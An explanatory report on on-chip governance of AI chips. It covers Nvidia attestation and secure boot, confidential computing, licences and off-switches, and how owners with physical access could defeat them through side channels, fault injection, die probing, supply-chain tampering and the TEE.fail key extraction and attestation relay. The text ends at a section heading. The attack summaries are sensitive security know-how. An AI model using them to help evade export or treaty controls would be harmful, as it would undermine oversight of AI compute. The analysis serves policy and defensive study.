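# On-chip governance of AI hardware and its resistance to attackers with physical access

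## What on-chip governance is and the hardware it relies on

On-chip governance means building features into AI accelerators, or into the hardware attached to them, that monitor, verify or restrict how people use the chips. AI accelerators are processors designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. One example is the H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) from the American company Nvidia. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases the case for aiming rules at such chips on how they differ from data and algorithms, which anyone can copy and send around the world. Chips are physical objects, and a few companies, most of them in countries allied with the United States, control their supply.

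The idea grew out of a problem with export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but these controls act at the point of sale. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says that neither exporters nor the Commerce Department have a reliable way of knowing what happens to the chips afterwards. Some buyers resell them. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls it "indisputable" that chips are reaching unauthorized countries, including China, though nobody knows how many.

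In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two other people with diverting billions of dollars' worth of servers containing Nvidia chips to China. Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026) reported that the defendants allegedly sold the servers to a company in Southeast Asia and arranged for them to be shipped on to Chinese customers. MCAC's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Maryland state agency's copy of the prosecutors' announcement, also mentions false documents and "staged dummy servers to mislead inspectors". If that allegation is true, even a site visit may not show where the real servers went.

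The export controls also change. The United States has decided to allow sales to China of the H200, a chip closely related to the H100. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) expect this to ease Chinese firms' shortage of computing power in the short term. But any rule that treats buyers differently still depends on knowing who holds the chip.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

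*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts the proposals by purpose. Monitoring detects what someone is using computing power for. Verification lets a person prove a claim about that use to somebody who does not trust them. Enforcement constrains or penalises use that breaks the rules.

A meter is the simplest example of monitoring. The H100 already has performance counters that count arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. Programmers use them for debugging, and the user can reset them. A governance meter would have to count the same things, and O'Gara and colleagues specify that the user must not be able to reset it.

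As an example of verification, suppose a government requires developers to report every training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, as a US executive order did until it was revoked in January 2025. A developer whose run stayed below the threshold could show the regulator a statement saying so, signed by the chips, without handing over the model or the training data. The standard example of enforcement is an operating licence, which is a signed permission that expires. Without a valid licence, the chip stops working or slows down.

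The boundaries between these categories are loose. Ansari classes location checks as monitoring, although they require the chip to prove something to a remote server. Ansari also classes one kind of licence as verification, although a chip without it would slow down or halt. The labels describe purposes, and the same few pieces of security hardware serve all of them.

### The proposals of 2024

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024) gave on-chip governance its name and defined its mechanisms as "secure physical mechanisms built directly into chips or associated hardware". Its premise was that export controls broad enough to work hurt American chip firms and alienate partner countries, and that smugglers evade them anyway. Rules enforced on the chip could be narrower, and the authorities could change them with a software update.

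The design centres on a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip's software is valid and up to date and, where the rules require one, that the chip has a current operating licence. If either check failed, the module would block the chip from operating. Owners would therefore have to install security fixes to keep their chips running. CNAS rejected secret monitoring and back doors in favour of a scheme in which users knowingly make claims that another party can check. The licence requirement deals with owners who refuse to take part or who acquired the chip illegally.

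CNAS held that much of the necessary technology already existed. Apple uses on-chip mechanisms to keep unauthorized applications off the iPhone, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. The hard part would be securing a chip against whoever holds it, because commercial versions "are not typically designed to defend against a well-resourced attacker" with physical access. CNAS estimated that leading firms could develop what was missing with 18 months to 4 years of work. Ansari cites a further 4 years before enough of the improved chips would be in use. CNAS suggested that the government encourage firms to start by promising them access to export markets in return for specified security features.

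RAND, an American research institute, published its own analysis the same year, under the name "hardware-enabled governance mechanisms". Ansari describes two of its designs. With "Offline Licensing", a GPU whose licence has expired drops to 1 per cent of its computing performance. RAND compared this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that switches on processor features for payment. With a "Fixed Set", a chip could exchange data at high speed only with a chosen group of other chips, which would keep owners from assembling them into larger clusters. Like CNAS, RAND was cautious about existing hardware, writing that the H100's protections "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

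### The parts inside the server

A data-centre GPU sits in a server with a host processor, an ordinary central processor (CPU) that runs the operating system and sends the GPU its work over a connection called PCIe. Inside the GPU's package, stacks of memory sit next to the main piece of silicon. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) explains that this on-package memory holds the model and its data unencrypted while the GPU works on them. The host processor's main memory is on separate chips, connected by wiring that someone with physical access to the machine can reach. Host processors with the right security features therefore encrypt what they store there.

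The GPU also contains several small control processors that run firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages the device. Whoever chooses the firmware largely determines what the chip does. Firmware is therefore a natural place to put a governance rule, and an owner who objects to the rule has an obvious reason to replace the firmware.

Digital signatures defend against firmware replacement. The manufacturer keeps a private key, a secret number, and uses it to compute a signature for each firmware file. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one. In practice, the manufacturer signs a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes.

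With secure boot, each piece of code that runs at startup verifies the signature on the next piece before letting it run. No earlier code can verify the first piece, so designers put it in memory that nobody can rewrite. That first code and the keys built in with it form the root of trust, and every later check depends on their integrity.

Secure boot keeps unapproved firmware out, but it gives no one outside the machine a way to verify this. That requires attestation, a signed statement of the chip's identity and loaded software that others can check remotely. The chip needs a device key, a secret unique to that chip, to sign the statement. For its Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100, Nvidia says it fuses this key into the silicon at manufacture and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host.

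A trusted execution environment (TEE) combines these elements. It is a part of a processor meant to prevent anyone, including the machine's operator, from reading or altering the code and data inside it. Attestation lets a remote customer check that the environment is genuine before sending it anything. Companies sell this protection as confidential computing. An Nvidia GPU can provide it only when paired with an Intel or AMD host processor that has matching features, and Gu and colleagues note that anyone who breaks the host's TEE in effect defeats the GPU's protection too.

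Nvidia added these security features over several product generations. According to Nvidia, the V100 checked that its firmware was authentic. The next two generations added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old versions, and countermeasures against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip to cause an error they can exploit. The H100 added attested start-up and a root of trust on the GPU itself.

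### One start-up, from power-on to signed report

Nvidia does not publish a full specification of how these parts work together. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed the sequence for the H100 by instrumenting Nvidia's open-source driver (the program on the host that controls the GPU), intercepting its messages to the chip, and comparing what they saw with Nvidia's patents and public statements. In outline, it runs like this:

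1. The board powers up. A security processor inside the GPU starts from code in its own read-only memory, which checks the signature on that processor's firmware. On boards that carry a separate security chip, that chip checks the same firmware as well.
2. The driver puts the next piece of firmware in ordinary host memory and tells the security processor where to find it, sending the hashes, public keys and signatures along. The security processor copies the firmware in, verifies it and only then lets it run.
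3. This firmware loads and verifies a larger program, which manages the GPU from then on.
4. The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive from it the keys that will protect the traffic between them.
5. The GPU mixes a secret fused into the chip with measurements (hashes) of its firmware to produce an attestation key. The device key signs a certificate for this new key, which ties it to that particular chip.
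6. A checking program in the protected part of the host, the verifier, collects a chain of five certificates. The chain leads from the attestation key through the device key up to Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root, in case somebody has tampered with the driver, and asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
7. The verifier requests the report. It contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting, and the attestation key signs the whole.
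8. The verifier compares those hashes with reference values that Nvidia publishes. One mismatch means that the GPU is not in its expected state. If everything matches, the user can declare the GPU ready and start work.

With the confidential mode on, a firewall also blocks most of the host's direct access to the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues read all of the roughly 4.2 million positions in the register space, and 99.78 per cent returned zero. Another 1,042 still returned values, but the researchers could not tell whether any of those matter because Nvidia does not document what most registers do. They also could not determine which of the GPU's internal processors signs the report, because a talk by Nvidia engineers contradicts the company's patents.

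The attestation report identifies the chip and its firmware, but not the chip's location or the model it is training. Evidence about the customer's program has to come from the host processor's own attestation, which a service can bundle with the GPU's, as *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes. The whole chain depends on Nvidia's honesty and competence as the issuer of certificates, and on the secrecy of a key stored in hardware that the owner possesses.

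### What exists and what does not

Ansari's taxonomy of April 2026 covers 20 mechanisms, of which 7 are for monitoring, 6 for verification and 7 for enforcement. It rates each on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or production systems. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research, those that "require R&D" are plausible but lack working prototypes, and "speculative" ones are concepts with no clear way to build them. Several mechanisms have two ratings, one for an easy version and one for a hard version. The table below divides the ratings by whether the mechanism depends on a feature in the chip.

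| Readiness | Depends on a feature in the chip | Works without one |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | None | Cloud billing records; recognising AI training in cooperative data centres; power monitoring; analysis of trade data; physical inspection; suspending cloud customers; export controls; reporting of large training runs |
| Near-term | Location checks by software; remote attestation using commercial TEEs | Recognising AI training that someone is disguising; identity checks on cloud customers; chip registries; outside limits on cluster size; wider controls on chipmaking supplies |
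| Requires R&D | Metering of operations; proof of what a workload did; training logs for later checking; FlexHEG, a design with a separate guarantee processor in a tamper-proof enclosure; attestation that withstands a state with physical access; off-switches; remote disablement; hardware-enforced licences | None |
| Speculative | Limits on chip-to-chip networking; training runs that start only when several parties sign | None |

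Every mechanism that is ready now is administrative or monitors the chip from outside. The mechanisms that a treaty between rivals would need most, such as metering and hardware off-switches, are among the least mature, and Ansari treats this mismatch as the main finding. Remote attestation appears on two rows because a product that protects cloud customers may not hold up against a government that has the chip in its laboratory.

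The readiness ratings come from a review of published work, not from tests on hardware, and a mechanism rated as ready may not resist attack. For example, software that recognises AI training from power draw and network traffic counts as deployable because it reached 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to disguise their work.

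At least one of Ansari's premises was out of date when the paper was published. Ansari writes that the central limitation of GPU-based attestation is that confidential computing does not yet cover several GPUs at once. In the NVIDIA white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) describe a mode in which up to eight Blackwell GPUs share one protected environment and encrypt the traffic between them. Despite this progress, the rating probably stands, because a frontier training run can use more than 100,000 GPUs.

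### Privacy products, governance proposals and draft law

Much confusion about on-chip governance comes from assuming that a feature Nvidia sells is the one a policy paper proposes, or that the law already requires it.

Nvidia sells confidential computing as privacy for cloud customers. The white paper's stated goals are to stop the operator of a machine from reading or altering a customer's code and data, and to stop "basic physical attacks", such as using a device to read data passing between components. Nvidia did not design the product to withstand "sophisticated physical attacks", which the white paper lists as out of scope. This limit may be reasonable for a hospital renting GPUs from a large cloud company, because the hospital wants the check to succeed and can take its data elsewhere if it fails.

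In on-chip governance, the party seeking assurance is instead a regulator or a foreign government, and the party it distrusts owns the chip. O'Gara and colleagues say that the physical security of existing TEEs does not address untrusted hardware operators. The confidential mode is also optional, and a GPU still computes with it switched off, so an owner can choose not to produce a report. Attestation alone therefore does not enforce anything, which is why CNAS paired it with a licence. Nvidia's full confidential mode also disables the performance counters because they could reveal what a customer is doing, but a regulator who wanted to meter training would need trustworthy readings of that kind.

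Gloria Z is more hopeful about building on the commercial products. Before opening a private session, a customer's software performs a check much like the one an auditor would do, and companies have a financial reason to fix the weaknesses they find. This argument seems right for software flaws and for the cost of running large models privately. It is less convincing for physical attacks, because the products' makers have so far excluded the case that matters to a regulator from what they protect against.

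No US law yet requires any of these features. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was considering in November 2026 for inclusion in the annual defence bill, would require covered chips sent abroad to carry a "chip security mechanism". The term would include measures outside the chip. The committee text quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, includes periodic on-site audits among the options, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also lists "company attestations", which are declarations by a company rather than reports signed by a chip. The Commerce Department would choose among the options, so an exporter could end up complying without any change to the chip.

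## Attackers who hold the chip, and what the case for on-chip governance assumes

Engineers who secure a system start from a threat model, which sets out who might attack, what that attacker can do, and which attacks the system does not have to withstand. Commercial confidential computing is designed for cloud customers, who have to trust the company hosting the machine not to take the hardware apart. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the TEE in AMD's server processors, therefore counts that company as a trusted party.

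In 2025 researchers disclosed two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that defeat this kind of protection with a device plugged in between a server's memory and its slots. The AMD primer treats them as confirmation that physical attacks belong outside the threat model. The primer and *TEE Anchor* (2026) both argue that a tightly guarded data centre is a good defence, because somebody has to install the device on the machine itself.

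That is sensible advice for a cloud customer. In on-chip governance, however, the guards may work for the attacker.

Unlike a burglar, an owner can move a server to a laboratory, work on it for months without anyone raising the alarm, and ruin several chips while learning how to attack the next one. The owner's time is still somewhat limited, because AI accelerators go out of date. O'Gara and colleagues assume a working life of around three years, or an upgrade every two, and suggest that attackers would have to start again if each generation fixed the weaknesses of the last. But older chips can stay valuable for a long time, as the H200's expected usefulness to Chinese firms suggests.

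Players who cheat at video games usually do so on their own computers, so the owner is the adversary. CNAS included games that rely on a Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip, among its precedents for on-chip governance. But *TPM-Attest* (2026), a design for catching cheats with such a module, excludes attackers who tap the wiring between components or attach a malicious device. Few players would do either to win a game. The precedent shows that a remote party can check an owner's software, but it gives little evidence of whether that check would withstand an owner with a laboratory.

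### How strong an attacker to plan for

CNAS sorts attackers by how much they will spend and how much they fear discovery. In a "minimally adversarial" context, they will spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a "covertly adversarial" one, they will spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. In an "openly adversarial" one, they will spend very large sums and do not mind being discovered. CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone trying to get around a mechanism, so the term covers a domestic company evading a regulation as well as a hostile government.

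Ansari sorts them by who they are:

- Tier 1 consists of firms avoiding licence costs or reporting duties. They mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence checks, or restructure their work to disguise it.
- Tier 2 consists of well-resourced non-state groups in countries that leave them alone. They can carry out physical attacks, but only on selected chips.
- Tier 3 consists of states with failure-analysis laboratories, which have the equipment to open a chip, probe its wiring and alter its circuits.

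In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) describes an off-switch made of thousands of small circuits spread across each chip. It is meant mainly to stop a non-state project with a budget of perhaps $1 billion from covertly unlocking and using 10,000 or more chips. Petrie calls a state that attacks openly the "ambitious" threat model. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) aimed to resist tampering even by states, because they wanted their FlexHEG design to support international agreements. Ansari quotes their warning that "early versions may need to compromise on security".

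The definitions place three hard cases as follows:

| Case | CNAS's context | Ansari's tier | Petrie's design target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reseller who diverts chips to a forbidden buyer | Minimally or covertly adversarial | 1 | Below the main target, unless the reseller supplies a larger project |
| A cloud firm hiding a training run from treaty inspectors | Covertly adversarial | 1, or 3 if its government helps | Close to the main target |
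| A state laboratory with smuggled chips | Openly adversarial | 3 | The "ambitious" case |

A reseller may never need to attack a chip, as the allegations in the Super Micro case illustrate. But if chips reported their location or needed a licence, the reseller's customers would have a reason to pay for tampering, and the reseller could hire a specialist to do it. Physical modification has some precedent as a business. O'Gara and colleagues mention reports from 2023 of assembly lines that reconfigured consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centres.

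CNAS's scale also fits some sellers poorly because it assumes that attackers with more money are also bolder. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly sell H100s that are subject to US controls. Such a vendor may have a small budget and still not fear American officials. Evidence of tampering would not deter them, but a fairly modest physical barrier might.

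The cloud firm, by contrast, has a large budget and a great deal to lose. It can also disguise tampering as maintenance, since a company with tens of thousands of chips regularly replaces faulty ones and its technicians have ordinary reasons to open servers. Ansari's first tier seems too mild for a company that could hire the same specialists as a government, and Petrie's billion-dollar project is a better description. Evidence of tampering is most useful in this case, because inspectors visit and the firm fears what they might find.

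Ansari argues that protection against states need not be perfect, provided that an attack leaves evidence that someone can find later. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material. This standard works only for states that have signed an agreement and let inspectors in, so it does not deter a state laboratory with smuggled chips in a country that never agreed to inspections. Such a laboratory may also need only a handful of chips, if its purpose is to find a method that others can use on thousands. A design that tolerates losing a few chips, as Petrie's does, is safe only if what the laboratory learns from them cannot be used to attack the rest.

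### What physical attacks need and what they yield

The least invasive approach is to observe signals between components. The attacker needs access to the wiring on a circuit board or in a connector but does not have to open the chip. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites the Hermes Attack, in which researchers recovered entire neural networks from unencrypted PCIe traffic between a host and its GPU. Nvidia's confidential mode encrypts that traffic, which leaves the host's memory as the more exposed target. When current host processors encrypt that memory, they turn the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text, and TEE.fail exploited this repetition. *TEE Anchor* attributes both of the 2025 attacks largely to this property, which only a change to the processor's hardware can remove.

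An attacker can also attempt a side-channel attack by measuring a chip's power consumption or electromagnetic emissions, which vary slightly with the data the chip is processing. By comparing recordings of many operations that use the same secret key, the attacker may be able to work out the key. Ansari considers commercially available equipment sufficient for this when the target is a small, poorly protected circuit. Designers can make a circuit's timing and power use more uniform, but this takes up space on the chip, and Ansari doubts that Petrie's budget of about 40,000 transistors for each security circuit leaves enough room. Petrie proposes storing no secrets in the circuit, since one that only checks signatures needs only a public key.

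An attacker can induce a fault with, for instance, a change in voltage or a laser pulse, but needs precise timing and usually many attempts. The fault may only cause the chip to skip a single check, but if that check was on the firmware's signature, the attacker's own code can run. Petrie notes that faults are usually unreliable even against one security mechanism, and relies on the difficulty of causing them in thousands of separate circuits. A conventional design with one root of trust lacks this protection, so one successful fault may be enough to extract a key that remains useful long afterwards.

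Probing or editing the die, the piece of silicon inside the chip's packaging, requires a laboratory. The attacker removes the packaging, then reads signals directly from the circuits or changes them with a focused ion beam, which can remove or deposit tiny amounts of material. In principle, this can expose a stored secret or disconnect a check. Petrie observes that the most common ion-beam tools cannot resolve features as small as those on the latest AI chips, and that extra layers of metal wiring make the right spot harder to find. However, O'Gara and colleagues note that ion beams and electron microscopes are getting cheaper. Chipmakers need this equipment to find faults in their products, so it will remain on the market. Ansari concludes that a state could alter individual chips but that altering thousands, one at a time, is economically implausible.

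Compromising the supply chain avoids that problem, because the attacker changes the design before the factory makes the chips. The attacker needs a position inside a design supplier, a foundry (the factory that makes the silicon) or a packaging firm. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) assumes such an attacker, who alters a chip's arithmetic circuits so that they wear out early and produce errors, yet still pass the designer's final tests. The aim there is sabotage, but someone in the same position could weaken a governance feature in every chip in the production run. Ansari regards this kind of attack as the more serious threat from states.

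To catch such changes, Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart a sample of finished chips and imaging them. O'Gara and colleagues note that the complexity that makes modern chips hard to attack also makes them hard to audit. Under a treaty, both sides would have reason to worry about the supply chain. A country that buys foreign chips may suspect that their off-switches have a second use, so Petrie's security goals include preventing anyone from using the security circuits to block legitimate work or leak data.

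### Five premises and a conclusion

The case for on-chip governance depends on five premises:

1. A verifier can tell a genuine chip's report from a forgery.
2. The report shows what the verifier wants to know.
3. The chip does not work without permission.
4. The chip's design prevents tampering, or someone notices it.
5. The cost of defeating the mechanism rises with the number of chips.

If they all hold, the argument goes, evading the rules at scale costs more than complying with them.

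Telling a genuine report from a forgery depends on the device key staying secret. An attacker who holds the chip might extract the key through side-channel measurements, induced faults or probing. O'Gara and colleagues describe how this could defeat a location check. The owner might load the key onto a second chip in a permitted country, which would answer the server's requests with valid signatures while the original chip ran somewhere else.

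Even a genuine report does not show a regulator how large a training run was if it covers only the chip and its firmware. Each chip performs only a small part of a large run, so the regulator would have to combine reports from the whole cluster and be sure that no chips were missing. That depends partly on good records of who owns which chips.

Requiring an operating licence can stop an owner from refusing to report, but only if the licence controls something the owner cannot do without. Petrie considers an owner who rewrites a program to use only circuits with no licence check, and recommends auditing the chip's layout to make sure every path passes through several checks. An attacker can also get around the licence without physically attacking the chip, by stealing the authority's private signing key and issuing valid licences for every chip that accepts that key.

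The premise about tampering covers both preventing it and detecting it. Prevention is up to the chip's designers, while detection requires an inspector who can reach the chip and knows which chips should be there. CNAS thinks evidence of tampering could be enough where occasional inspections are possible, and it would back up on-chip mechanisms with ownership tracking and some form of inspection. An inspector who looks only for signs that someone has opened the package would miss an alteration made at the foundry, because the chip left the factory that way.

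The conclusion depends most on the assumption that an attacker's costs rise with the number of chips attacked. Editing chips one at a time fits this assumption well, since the thousandth chip needs nearly as much laboratory work as the tenth. The assumption doesn't fit a class break, which is an attack that works cheaply on every device of the same kind once someone has found it. Examples include exploiting a flaw in start-up code that nobody can rewrite, or extracting a secret that many chips share. Because the attacker pays for the research only once, such an attack may be the cheapest to repeat even if it was the hardest to discover.

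Not every mechanism needs all five premises, so the failure of one damages some proposals more than others. A location check can work without an off-switch if a law or contract penalises owners whose chips stop responding. Petrie's off-switch does not require the chip to prove its identity with a secret key.

Even with all five in place, the conclusion depends on how much a buyer loses by complying. A company that can get a licence by filling in a form has little to gain from attacking the chip in a laboratory, and modest protection may be enough to deter it. A buyer excluded by export controls would have to go without the chips to comply, so it might spend up to the full value of the computing power on defeating the lock. Petrie's billion-dollar project could spend $100,000 on each of 10,000 chips. An evader can also look for chips that have no lock, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that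 manufacturers keep producing more of those.

### Heim's reservations

Lennart Heim, a researcher who has argued that computing power is a particularly important target for AI governance, is more cautious about what hardware can do. Ansari quotes Heim and colleagues as saying that detailed checks on a customer's workload are "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data", though they thought confidential computing was getting closer to allowing such checks. This doubt would remain even if nobody tampered with a chip, because it is about whether a report can show what the verifier wants to know.

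In a broader study of computing power and AI governance, Girish Sastry, Heim and their colleagues described remote enforcement through hardware as "highly speculative" and "unproven". They also observed that each year developers can reach a given level of AI performance with less, cheaper and more widely dispersed computing power. Rules that apply only to large clusters of advanced chips would then cover less of the AI development they were written to govern, however secure the chips were.

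Some of Heim's concerns are about who holds the controls. With Markus Anderljung and Haydn Belfield, he warned that intrusive measures could infringe civil liberties and that centralised control of computing could entrench inequalities of power. Stronger locks would make this problem worse, because a wronged owner would also find them harder to bypass.

In a commentary for CNAS, Janet Egan and Heim argued that the United States should rent AI chips to China instead of selling them. This alternative would avoid much of the difficulty with physical access, because a customer who rents computing time over a network never holds the chip. The company to monitor would then be the one that hosts it.

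## Whether a chip can prove what it is

A remote verifier cannot recognise a chip by its serial number, model name, firmware version or anything else it sends openly, because anyone who has recorded this information, including the chip's owner, can send it from an ordinary computer. A chip can prove its identity only with something an impostor cannot copy, which in Nvidia, Intel and AMD products is a secret key.

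In a typical exchange, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and the chip signs it together with its report. The signature shows that the signer had the private key, and because it covers the nonce, the signer must have used the key after the request arrived and can't have replayed an old signature. A certificate from the manufacturer links the key to one particular chip.

A signature identifies a chip only while the signing key stays inside it. If the owner extracts the key, a program on any computer can produce signatures that a verifier cannot distinguish from the chip's. The first premise of on-chip governance is that a verifier can tell a genuine report from a forgery. This requires hardware that can keep a secret from its owner. Some researchers would rather recognise chips by small physical differences between them, which would leave no stored key to steal.

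### Two reports from one machine

The attestation report depends on the GPU's device key. Gu and colleagues infer from Nvidia's patents that only one of the GPU's internal processors can use that key. The driver on the host supplies three of the five certificates used to verify the report. The verifier does not have to trust the driver, because each certificate is signed by the level above it, up to the root that the verifier already holds.

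The host processor runs a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that the operator of the real machine cannot read it. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The customer's program runs inside the virtual machine, which holds the data before the GPU receives it and has full control over the GPU's configuration.

The host processor has its own keys and certificates. On an Intel machine, a small protected program written by Intel certifies the keys that sign reports. This program uses a provisioning certification key, which is specific to the processor and has a certificate issued by Intel (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025, *Proof of Cloud*). On an AMD machine, a separate security processor signs the reports. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, it uses a key derived from secrets that AMD fuses into each chip at manufacture.

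A remote customer must therefore check two reports, one with a certificate chain ending at Nvidia and the other with a chain ending at Intel or AMD. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks both together and supports the H100 and Nvidia's newer B200. *C8s* (2026), a design for running clusters of confidential virtual machines, puts the GPU's evidence into a combined report for the whole machine.

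Putting two reports in one file does not prove that they came from the same computer. The GPU's report covers its own firmware and settings and identifies its driver, but none of the contents that Gu and colleagues list identify the host. The verifier has to rely on software to connect the two. A verifier who trusts the host's report knows which program is running in the virtual machine, and can rely on that program to have requested the GPU's report from the attached GPU. This reasoning fails if someone has forged the host's report, even if the GPU's report is genuine.

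Running in this mode slows a machine modestly. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same machine with the protection on and off. Well-configured systems lost about 1 to 3 per cent of their speed when running trained language models and 10 to 13 per cent when training on eight GPUs. The training figure matters more for a rule that required attestation during training, but the paper did not measure training runs spread over many machines. It also took the security guarantee as given.

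### What the vendors exclude

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that a TEE separates three roles: one party runs the chip, another secures it, and a third controls the data. In the cloud, these might be Microsoft, Intel and a bank. Under on-chip governance, the company that runs the chip often controls the data too, and the regulator who wants the assurance has none of these roles.

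Nvidia's threat model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, includes an attacker who controls the host's operating system, monitors and alters traffic between the processor and the GPU, installs different firmware, or removes the GPU and puts it back. It excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" such as opening the package to probe the GPU's internal wiring or memory. They explain that the dense, layered packaging makes such probing difficult and likely to destroy the chip, though an owner with thousands of GPUs can afford to ruin some.

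Intel and AMD exclude more. Intel (2025) states that its server memory encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities", so it is not meant to stop such an attacker from altering the encrypted data or restoring an older copy. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". Nvidia's confidential mode needs one of these processors, so a customer who buys the GPU also accepts the processor's exclusions.

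The sales material gives a different impression. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that the company's protection "extends to on-premises model deployments", meaning machines on a customer's own site. Red Hat (2026), which sells software for these systems, says that the GPU's root of trust ensures the firmware "has not been tampered with by the device owner". Secure boot does block an owner who only installs altered firmware, but a regulator who read Red Hat's claim without the threat model could easily conclude that NVIDIA had designed the GPU to resist attacks by its owner in general.

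Some of the remaining protection comes from the difficulty of obtaining equipment. When several H100s work together in Nvidia's Protected PCIe mode, they do not encrypt the traffic between them. According to a reply on Nvidia's developer forum, in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a physical attack could compromise this traffic, but a device able to decode Nvidia's proprietary link may be hard to find. Defenders had made a similar argument about the cost of tapping a server's main memory, which they overestimated by a factor of more than a hundred. Encrypting the link, as Blackwell GPUs do, is better protection than relying on equipment being hard to obtain.

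### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues described in *TEE.fail* how they attacked servers with DDR5, the current standard for main memory. They used a plug-in device that records the encrypted data passing to and from memory. An attacker needs both physical access and control of the server's operating system, which an owner has.

Earlier work put the equipment for this kind of attack at around $170,000. The team built theirs for less than $1,000, mostly from second-hand equipment, and says hobbyists could do the same. This price does not include the server or the researchers' time, some of which went into working out how Intel's processors spread data across memory modules so that they could record the right data. The first successful attack must therefore have cost much more than $1,000 in skilled labour, but anyone repeating it could skip much of that work.

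The researchers recovered an Intel processor's provisioning certification key from a single signing operation, on a machine that had every available update and Intel's fully trusted status. Intel's certifying program runs on the main processor, so its working data passes through main memory in encrypted form. The encryption is deterministic, so an observer can recognise a repeated value without decrypting it. When the program signs something, it looks up numbers in a table, and which numbers it looks up depends on the key. The researchers recognised which entries it fetched and used them to work out the key.

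With that key, the team could sign reports for confidential virtual machines that did not exist. They then tried this on systems in real use, including BuilderNet, which handles millions of dollars a month as part of the Ethereum blockchain's infrastructure. They showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection.

The test most relevant to AI chips involved dstack, a toolkit for running applications inside Intel's confidential virtual machines. The researchers took a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own. Two applications, a programming notebook host and a front end for a language model, passed Nvidia's attestation even though their workloads ran without any protection from a trusted execution environment (TEE).

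The team extracted the Intel processor's keys but no key from an Nvidia GPU. They did not need one, because a real GPU had produced a genuine signature. A nonce shows that a reply is recent, but it does not prevent this attack, because an attacker can forward the verifier's request to a GPU somewhere else and send back the answer.

A regulator could confirm that a particular GPU still exists and responds by checking the GPU's signature alone, which the TEE.fail attack did not break. Confirming that an approved training program ran on that GPU also requires the host's report, which an owner with the right equipment can forge.

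The results on AMD machines were narrower. The team extracted the signing keys of a standard cryptographic program running inside a confidential virtual machine, but did not report extracting the key that AMD's security processor uses to sign attestation reports. AMD had recently added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software, but a device attached to the memory bypasses that software.

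Two attacks disclosed shortly before TEE.fail worked on older servers with DDR4 memory, and Intel says both could expose its attestation keys. In WireTap, some of the TEE.fail researchers passively recorded encrypted data and built a dictionary of what it stood for. In Battering RAM, a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham used a device that misdirects memory requests to read and change protected data. An optional integrity check on newer Intel processors helps against Battering RAM. TEE.fail's passive recording works on those processors too, and SecurityWeek quotes its researchers as calling the step from DDR4 to DDR5 "critical" because it let them attack the latest confidential virtual machines.

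Neither manufacturer treated TEE.fail as a flaw to repair. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel lists three recent generations of its Xeon server processors as affected and says the research does not change its "previous out of scope statement". AMD said it planned no mitigations. Machines already in use will therefore stay vulnerable to their owners. The Hacker News (2025) reports that there was no evidence of the attack being used outside research. It also says software changes could reduce the risk, though the researchers expected them to be expensive.

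The vendors had published the exclusion years earlier, and stronger encryption would limit how much memory a chip could protect. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up the safer scheme of its earlier desktop processors to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

### A root secret taken without touching the machine

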